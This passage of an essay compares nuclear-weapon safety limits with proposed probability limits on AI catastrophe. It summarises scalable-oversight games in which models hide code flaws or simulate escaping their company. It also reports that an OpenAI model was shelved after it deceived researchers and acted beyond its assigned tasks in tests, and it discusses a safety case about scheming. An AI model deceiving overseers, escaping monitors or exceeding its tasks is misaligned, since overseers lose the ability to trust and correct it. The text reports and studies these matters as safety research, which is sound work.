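where a is the yearly limit from the table, T the number of years a weapon stays in service, and n the number of weapons of that size. If the country had 1,000 of the largest bombs and kept each for ten years, the limit would be 1 in 10 million per bomb. The report recommends this figure as a design goal for every weapon. It also guesses that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental explosions as faulty parts. If the goal led to a "militarily unusable" weapon, the limit for a large one loaded on an aircraft or missile could be as loose as 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times the risk.

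The report gives reasons to doubt its comparison with natural disasters. People see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists, and political pressure might then restrict the weapons program. The report also warns that the United States might mistake an accident for an enemy attack and retaliate.

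The risk that an accidental explosion starts a war could outweigh the harm from the blast itself. Suppose that risk were 1% and the war would kill 100 million Americans. Each accident would then cause a million deaths on average, however small the bomb. At the limit of 1 in 125 a year, that is 8,000 expected American deaths a year, compared with about 500 from natural disasters.

The report barely explains where the numbers in the table came from. Hellman tries to reconstruct them in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power, and the damaged area grows with the square of that distance. A bomb ten times as powerful therefore damages about 4.6 times the area, so its limit should be about 4.6 times stricter. The table roughly follows this pattern.

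Hellman also assumes that the limits were meant to keep expected deaths equal to the 500 a year from natural disasters. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would then imply that one large bomb kills 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. He calls this ridiculous and suspects sloppy work. But he overlooks that the peacetime limits are a tenth of the disaster rate, which lowers the implied death toll to 5 million. A bomb of more than 10 megatons could conceivably kill that many people in New York, but the figure is far too high for most places.

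Hellman doesn't endorse the principle behind the limits, but he applies it to a full nuclear war. If the war killed 100 million Americans, its probability would have to stay below 1 in 200,000 a year. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, he writes that most people he asks expect nuclear deterrence to last on the order of 100 years, which implies an annual risk 2,000 times higher than that limit.

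### One switch at Goldsboro

Early nuclear weapons crashed or fell from aircraft fairly often, but these accidents could not cause a nuclear explosion because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States adopted weapons with the material sealed inside. Switches and sensors then had to keep electricity away from the detonators, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

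On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts one of them at 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out this bomb's safety pins and started its generator. Its parachute opened, as it would have in an attack, and more of the firing sequence followed. Of its four safety mechanisms, only the ready/safe switch held. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in 1969 that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

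The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts the bomb needed to explode. This bomb was further from detonating than the first, because its high-voltage battery had never started. Even so, it showed that a crash could move the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

Such switches could also fail without a crash. In 1962, crews at an overseas base found four bombs with their switches in the armed position. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, says an engineer took seven months to trace the cause to a loose nut in an aircraft's junction box. The nut had connected a disused heating circuit to the wire that armed the bombs.

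Before the Goldsboro accident, Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to the aircraft's breakup. The kit was in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed it.

### The limits of 1968

By the late 1960s, a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation, but nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the political danger of applying the figure to each weapon. If the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that at least one would explode would be about 1 in 100.

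Walske consulted them and issued new limits in March and April 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces the text. The limits for accidental detonation caused by faulty components, before a weapon receives the signal that begins arming it, are:

- In normal storage and operation, no more than one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, no more than one in a million per weapon exposure or accident.

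The rule for normal conditions gives 10,000 weapons a combined risk of about 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The rule for abnormal conditions limits the risk once an accident has happened, however rare accidents are, so it is much stricter than a limit on lifetime risk. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a crash during its life, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of detonating if it is. Its lifetime risk is one in a million, but its risk per crash is 1,000 times Walske's limit. Ten thousand such weapons would have about ten crashes among them, with a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion.

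The limit also gives engineers a usable target, since they control how a bomb responds to a fire but not how often the Air Force flies it. But it doesn't cap the total risk, which rises with the number of accidents. The United States reduced that number in 1968, when it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) attributes the decision to ballistic missiles, rising costs and the accidents themselves.

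Walske's limits apply to faulty components in the absence of arming signals, so they don't cover an explosion caused by someone sending those signals by mistake. If the 1957 report was right that human error was the larger danger, a weapon could meet both limits and still carry much of its original risk.

The other rule of 1968 concerns the conventional explosive inside the bomb. In most designs, this explosive forms a shell around the nuclear material and must detonate evenly to squeeze the material inward. A bullet, a fire or a hard impact would usually set off the shell at a single point. Walske required that the chance of a nuclear explosion stronger than four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million, wherever on the shell that point was. The bomb's shape and materials had to ensure this without a separate safety device.

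Walske's rule covers a detonation at "any one point", so a bomb has to be safe even if an accident strikes its weakest point. A design can't meet the limit on the grounds that such an accident is unlikely. Stevens describes a design in which a detonation at one particular point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Its defenders put the chance of an accident striking that point at 1 in 1,000 as well, and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. Stevens objects that such multiplication tends to hide errors. If each figure is ten times too low, the product is a hundred times too low.

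### Burned circuit boards

Engineers could not check the one-in-a-million limit by waiting for accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon meets it, they would need to observe about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The United States had had far too few accidents for useful statistics, and no two were quite alike.

Calculation was a poor substitute. Military contractors claimed risks below one in ten billion, but Stevens, who led Sandia's new nuclear safety department, saw no data that could support such numbers. His department tried to count every way an electrical system could fail. To avoid using secret bomb designs, his staff gave a computer the wiring of an imaginary electric stove with similar switches, but even the stove had too many possible failures to examine.

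The department also burned and crushed real components. Engineers had relied on plastic insulation to keep circuits apart, but in a fire the plastic charred and conducted electricity. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow or a stray current could close a switch. To persuade laboratory managers and visiting defense officials, the department displayed the damaged parts in what Weaver calls a "burned board room". After one test revealed a fault in a weapon that had just entered production, Sandia had production stopped and the few finished units recalled, then added fuses.

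These findings cast doubt on the method of proving safety from a circuit diagram, because a fire could create connections that weren't on the diagram. Stevens's staff therefore stopped trying to predict everything a bomb might do in an accident and looked for a design that would respond the same way in almost any accident.

### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

Sandia worked out the new design between 1969 and 1972. Weaver explains it through four principles.

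Isolation means keeping electricity away from the parts that can set off the bomb. A strong metal barrier surrounds the detonators and the equipment that fires them, so that electricity from a loose wire, a lightning strike or an outside battery can't reach them.

The bomb must still work in war, so the barrier needs an opening for the arming signals, guarded by a switch called a strong link. The strong link opens the path only for a complicated pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, a principle called incompatibility. The bomb doesn't store the pattern, and the strong link locks itself permanently if it receives a wrong one. By contrast, the ready/safe switch at Goldsboro could respond to an ordinary 28-volt current, which many faults in an aircraft can supply.

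A long fuel fire might eventually melt both the barrier and the strong link. Inoperability deals with this by making an essential part of the firing system, called the weak link, fail earlier. The weak link may be a capacitor containing a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong link fails. Designers put the links close together so that both are exposed to the same fire. They don't have to predict how hot the fire will be or how it will spread, as long as the weak link always fails first.

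Independence means that whatever defeats one layer of protection should leave the others working. The 1990 House report, from a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, describes two strong links, one that needs a code from the crew and one that needs motion matching the weapon's proper flight path. A short circuit might imitate the code, but a bomb on a runway would still lack the motion that the second link needs.

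### Multiplying two layers

According to the panel, tests and analysis could show that a single strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. With two independent links, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which meets Walske's limit for accidents. A third such layer would bring it to one in a billion.

With this method, engineers can test each link separately. About 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a link fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Testing both links takes about 6,000 trials instead of three million. But multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently, which these trials don't show.

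Suppose that 1 in 100,000 accidents crushes the bomb in a way that defeats both links at once. The total risk would be about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. Making each link ten times more reliable would barely help, because the crushing accidents alone account for 10 in a million. The designers would have to make the links fail in different ways, or find a weak link that breaks in every such accident.

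The assumption of independence failed badly at Goldsboro. If each of the bomb's four mechanisms had a 10% chance of failing in a crash, and they failed independently, three or more would fail together in about 1 crash in 270. But the aircraft's breakup both pulled out the pins and released the bomb into conditions much like those of a real attack. Because the mechanisms shared a cause of failure, they gave less protection than their number suggested. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon grows more complex.

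### Half the stockpile by 1990

When Walske issued his limits, he wrote that he expected them to add no time or cost to weapons development. The first weapon with the new safety system, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. At the beginning of 1990, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the system. The Drell panel concluded that the rest did not meet the official safety criteria.

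The panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive. Weaver writes that the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories hesitated to make drastic and expensive changes to weapons already in service. Both can be right, since building in a strong link from the start costs less than opening up thousands of finished bombs. The government mostly waited for old weapons to be retired. Its improvement program had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new weapons. An earlier review called it "distressing" that officials knew of technical improvements in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

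The SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers, had caused concern since 1974 because an aircraft fire might scatter its plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. It nevertheless stayed on bombers that were kept ready to take off. The government removed it in 1990, after the danger became public.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also have favored faster action. Suppose an older weapon would explode in 1 accident in 1,000, causing a loss of $1 trillion, Mueller and Stewart's figure for a nuclear explosion at a port. The expected loss per accident would be $1 billion, and a second strong link would reduce it to $1 million. Even with only one accident every ten years, that link would be worth about $100 million a year. A third link would add only about $100,000 a year. For losses of this size, protection beyond roughly Walske's limit would therefore add little value.

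There was a separate dispute over reliability. The armed forces want a weapon that always works when they intend it to and never explodes otherwise, but every added safety switch is another part that could fail in war and turn the bomb into a dud. The Army resisted extra sensors on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

The same conflict weakened the new system on the B61, the first bomb to have it. NATO kept some B61s on F-4 fighters ready for quick takeoff, but the aging aircraft could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens wanted the crew to send it from the ground at the last practical moment. Instead, the Air Force used a bypass switch when it loaded the bombs, which left them on alert with one of their two protections disabled. By the panel's rating, the remaining protection could guarantee a limit of only 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in a million.

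In 1972 the Army also tried to interpret the limit more loosely. In a briefing to Walske on a missile defense system, it presented a weaker limit for the complete weapon and argued that one in a million still applied to the warhead alone. Walske rejected this reading and asked whether the evidence supported even the weaker number. Stevens answered that nobody could predict how the circuits would behave in an accident. A further study found that a single electrical fault could have burned out a safety switch and activated the launch circuits of one of the system's missiles. The Army corrected that fault and, for dangers it couldn't correct in time, agreed to leave the warhead disconnected until just before the missile went into its silo.

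In both disputes, the limit gave the engineers a standard to appeal to, but someone with authority still had to enforce it. The Drell panel wanted independent "red teams" to look for overlooked dangers in every weapon and to be able to go directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if the designers disagreed.

### What a clean record proves

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, not even a partial one. This is good evidence against a very high risk. If 100 weapons with their nuclear material inside had been through serious accidents, and each had a 10% chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of no detonation would be 0.003%.

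The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is weak evidence that weapons meet the limit of 1 in a million per accident. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times too high, the chance of getting through 100 accidents without a nuclear detonation would still be about 90%. Many early accidents provide no evidence because the bombs' nuclear material was stored separately. The record since 1968 also reflects fewer flights with nuclear weapons and the retirement of older designs. A Pentagon official told Congress that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons" (quoted in Mello, 1995, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

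In the mid-1970s, a review of the stockpile found that analysts couldn't show how unsafe any weapon was in some kinds of accident. Senior officials nevertheless decided that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, they could study the problem further and make improvements gradually. Sandia's experts disagreed and later identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention.

In the late 1980s, faster computers let scientists model an accidental explosion in three dimensions instead of two. The Drell panel reported that these calculations showed a greater risk for some warheads than experts had believed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe this problem, in which a calculated risk of one in a million can be wrong because the calculation itself is flawed.

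The panel saw "nothing magic" about one in a million and thought it most important to be confident that a weapon met the limit. In any dispute, it wanted the weapon's supporters to prove the weapon safe, and would not accept a lack of evidence of danger as proof. A probability limit does not require proof that a disaster is impossible, which is the demand Schneier objects to. Energy Department policy in 1990 defined "prevent" as to minimize the possibility of an accident, not to rule it out. Stevens, quoted by the National Security Archive (2022), wanted the public to understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

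## Whether AI systems could be held to a probability limit

The designers of hydrogen bombs set limits on the probability of accidents that could destroy a city. More than a decade earlier, the physicists building the first atomic bomb had worried that its heat might start nuclear reactions in the air, set the whole atmosphere on fire and kill everyone. They had no past cases to learn from, and nobody would have survived a mistake, so their decision is the closest precedent for choosing how much extinction risk from AI to accept.

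A probability limit for AI would avoid worst-case thinking, because it accepts some chance of disaster. It would also spare officials from repeating a cost-benefit analysis for every new model. But it needs someone to choose the limit and someone to show that a system meets it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

A nuclear fire could spread through the air only if each new region released more energy than it lost. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the Manhattan Project, estimated that the first test, Trinity, would not produce enough heat or pressure to start one. But according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two of the project's leaders, discussed the danger and concluded they needed more experiments.

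Later calculations found a large margin of safety. Hackaday (2023) explains that even a thermonuclear bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters would lose energy too quickly to start a runaway reaction. In an article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online after his death, Bethe (2020) wrote that reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than in a star, and that even the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon.

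Compton may have set a probability limit of his own. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959, and later accounts of her article differ. Nautilus reports that he would go ahead only if the calculated chance of ignition was below three in a million. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so these figures correspond to roughly 7,000 and 800 expected deaths.

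Bethe thought any such number was a mistake. When the scientist H.C. Dudley repeated the "three parts in a million" figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The atmosphere either can or can't burn this way, but until someone had measured the reactions, a probability could describe the chance that the physicists had made an error.

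### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls on researchers to calculate a similar number for AI. The paper, co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. It describes the Compton story as apocryphal and gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one in Nautilus.

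As a first step, Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from its company. They rated the models with the system used for chess players, then estimated how Guards would do against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher. In chess, a player with that advantage can expect to win about ten games out of eleven.

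The Guard would succeed 10% of the time in the hidden-flaw game and 9.4% in the escape game. It would do best as the judge of a debate, at 51.7%, but guessing would succeed half the time. Other industries would not accept safeguards this weak against a catastrophe. However, the models were following instructions to deceive and only pretended to escape, so the games don't provide a value for the Compton constant.

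Engels and colleagues also point out that the total risk depends on how often people have to keep control. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% after 69 years with one round a year, but after less than six years with one round a month. A probability limit therefore has to specify a unit of exposure, such as a year or a new model.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

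Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the limits that other industries use. The table shows some of these, along with an American reactor standard that Engels and colleagues cite:

| Risk | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
| American reactors: damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
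| British nuclear plants: death of a member of the public, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| British nuclear plants: the same risk, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million | Plant-year |

The aircraft limit is per flight hour and the limit for American reactors is per reactor per year, so the 100,000-fold difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how much stricter the aircraft limit is. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at exactly the limit would have one such failure every 20 years, while a hundred reactors at their limit would have one damaged core per century. Engels and colleagues also cite a limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, but that is a fatality rate, so it isn't comparable with the limit on failures.

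British regulators combine limits with cost-benefit analysis. When the risk is between their two figures, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Koessler and colleagues found hardly any who had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, with the shipping industry as the main exception. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

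### One in 80 million a year

A limit for extinction can be calculated from the number of expected deaths that society is willing to tolerate. If it tolerates 100 a year and 8 billion people are at risk, the limit is

100 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million a year

This limit covers all AI systems together, so if six companies each release two models a year and share the risk equally, each release can have a risk of only about 1 in a billion.

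The choice of 100 deaths a year is arbitrary. Tolerating 10,000 would make the limit 1 in 800,000. Keeping the figure at 100 but counting the 100 trillion future lives that extinction might prevent would make it about 1 in a trillion. The calculation also treats a tiny chance of extinction as no worse than 100 separate deaths every year, although many people would disagree. And it assigns all 100 deaths to extinction, leaving none for other disasters, such as an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10 million people.

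The limit's biggest omission is the benefits AI might bring. Suppose AI halved the world's death rate, saving about 31 million lives a year, but carried a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction. That risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, 80 times the tolerated number, so the limit would forbid it. A cost-benefit test that counted only people alive today would allow a yearly risk of up to about 0.4%, about 300,000 times the limit.

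Koessler and colleagues think that a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. A probability limit would then still depend on weighing costs and benefits, but society would do this once, in advance. This is an advantage because a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable.

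Published estimates are far above a limit of 1 in 80 million. The superforecasters' median works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 4,000 times the limit, and the AI experts' median is about 30,000 times the limit. These estimates may be unreliable, but a developer would need very strong evidence to show they were wrong by that much. Without it, enforcing the limit would amount to banning any system that could plausibly cause extinction.

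### What developers use instead

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safety measures when a model gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.

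A capability threshold is easier to test but doesn't show how large the risk is. Suppose a model raises a terrorist group's chance of making a deadly virus from 1% to 2%. If ten groups try every year, the model adds one attack per decade. If one group tries every ten years, the same model adds one per thousand years.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests. The risk thresholds would inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are still poor. They also want regulators to explore setting the thresholds, since a private company has little legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear.

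By late 2026 companies had done little of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers most often express acceptable risk as capability thresholds. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Their example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that two evaluators could easily interpret differently.

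*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 10% on how well it quantifies the risk it will tolerate. That developer's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable. The 2025 California law doesn't either. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and that a model could "plausibly" contribute to.

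The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Its section on catastrophic and other large-scale risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, divide risks into tiers, and explain which protections each tier requires. They also promise to use these criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies must define measurable tiers in advance, based on capabilities, but choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin in August 2026.

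Many companies measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. Suppose each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and each company includes its rivals' latest models in its baseline. Ten releases could then add one percentage point without any company exceeding the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

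### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can hold back a dangerous model without calculating a probability. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

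This is evidence that OpenAI's standard has some influence on its decisions, since shelving a major product is expensive. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Outsiders can't tell whether a model that "didn't quite" meet it was twice or a thousand times as dangerous as an acceptable one. They also can't tell whether OpenAI will keep the standard unchanged when a competitor is ahead.

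Outside auditors could help hold AI systems to a probability limit. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (Stan, 2026).

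None of these commitments sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But a company whose own standards are too weak could pass the audit while taking an unacceptable risk.

### Why bomb safety doesn't transfer easily

Sandia's engineers knew how their materials behaved, including the temperature at which a weak link would melt. They could also test thousands of identical parts, and a part behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

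AI developers have no equally reliable theory of how a learned system will behave. Jackson and colleagues explain that risk assessment works for reactors and spacecraft because engineers can specify most of the ways they might fail. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, because people use it for so many different tasks. The system's opaque reasoning makes the problem worse, and the probabilities of failure can change suddenly with a more capable version.

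Sandia could never have staged the three million bomb accidents needed to verify a limit of one in a million. AI developers can run exact copies of a model millions of times, but those tests measure its failure rate only in situations like the ones tested. Three million harmless answers to office tasks are weak evidence of how a model would act if it could take over a data center, especially if the model can recognize tests.

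Sandia met its limit for accidents by using independent layers, whose failure rates multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether AI developers can do the same. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that chance is 10%.

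Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, including training on human feedback and having AI systems debate each other, against seven possible causes of failure. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these causes. For example, a sudden jump in capability could make several methods fail even if they had worked on weaker systems. Developers under pressure to compete might also refuse to adopt any technique that made their models less useful. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions from the others, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own.

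A hostile AI could make shared weaknesses even more dangerous because, unlike a fire, it might search for them. Some protections would resemble Sandia's more closely. For instance, a computer with no network connection blocks an AI's messages to the outside world whatever the AI's goals are. But many customers want AI agents because they can use the internet, so this protection would remove much of the agents' value.

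### Safety cases

Developers can't measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so some write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can include a probability limit, but it can also rest on an argument that the system lacks the ability to cause a disaster.

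Google DeepMind published a case of this second kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it was as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation. Tests suggested the model didn't meet both conditions, so DeepMind concluded it could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and tests but finds serious gaps. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included any single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses. They also found no published estimate of the risk and couldn't tell whether "internal deployment"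 meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost more than $460 million, which is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that a single ordinary mistake can cause severe harm when it reaches enough machines.

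A safety case for an AI model can also become outdated quickly. DeepMind relied on its model lacking certain abilities, but the reviewers point out that developers are actively trying to improve some of them, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. By contrast, engineers' work on a new bomb doesn't make the strong link in an existing one easier to defeat.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI developers usually write a safety case once a model is nearly ready for release, and argue in it that tests found nothing too dangerous. In aviation, engineers build the case from the start of design, and it covers every decision that makes the aircraft safe. Successful test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made.

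Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Someone who has to defend a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries to counter this with a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the developer has looked for evidence against its own claim. Outside reviewers are probably a better remedy, because they have less to gain from finding that a model is safe.

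### Can a number that nobody can check be useful?

Critics worry that probability limits could give false comfort. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty in its estimates to get the answer it wants, with an "added veneer of plausibility". An estimate is easy to manipulate in this way when it multiplies several guesses. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 20% chance. The overall probability is about 1 in 3,100, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the company lowers each guess to 15%, the probability falls to about 1 in 13,000 and the model meets the limit.

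Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different group of assessors about each step. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen and another the chance that they release it successfully. Assessors who see only one step have less opportunity to steer the overall estimate toward a particular answer. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

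Jackson and colleagues reply to skeptics that building a risk model is useful even before it produces a reliable number, because it forces people to state their assumptions. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at one in a million. When they break the problem into steps, both give a 20% chance that an AI system has harmful goals and a 50% chance that it would act on them. They disagree only about whether the world's defenses would then fail, which the first analyst puts at 10% and the second at 0.001%. A realistic test of the defenses might settle their dispute, whereas further research on the system's goals would do little to resolve it.

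This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to enforce a limit of 1 in 80 million. Koessler and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which an estimate above the limit would require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but wouldn't automatically determine whether to release the model.

Developers could already enforce strict limits on smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. For example, a company could require that its agents break into another organization's computers less than once in a million tasks. If the agents completed about three million representative tasks without a break-in, the company could be 95% confident that they met this limit, at least under current conditions. A company that couldn't meet it would have little basis for claiming that its systems met a far stricter limit on catastrophe,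 though meeting it would not show that the risk of extinction was low.
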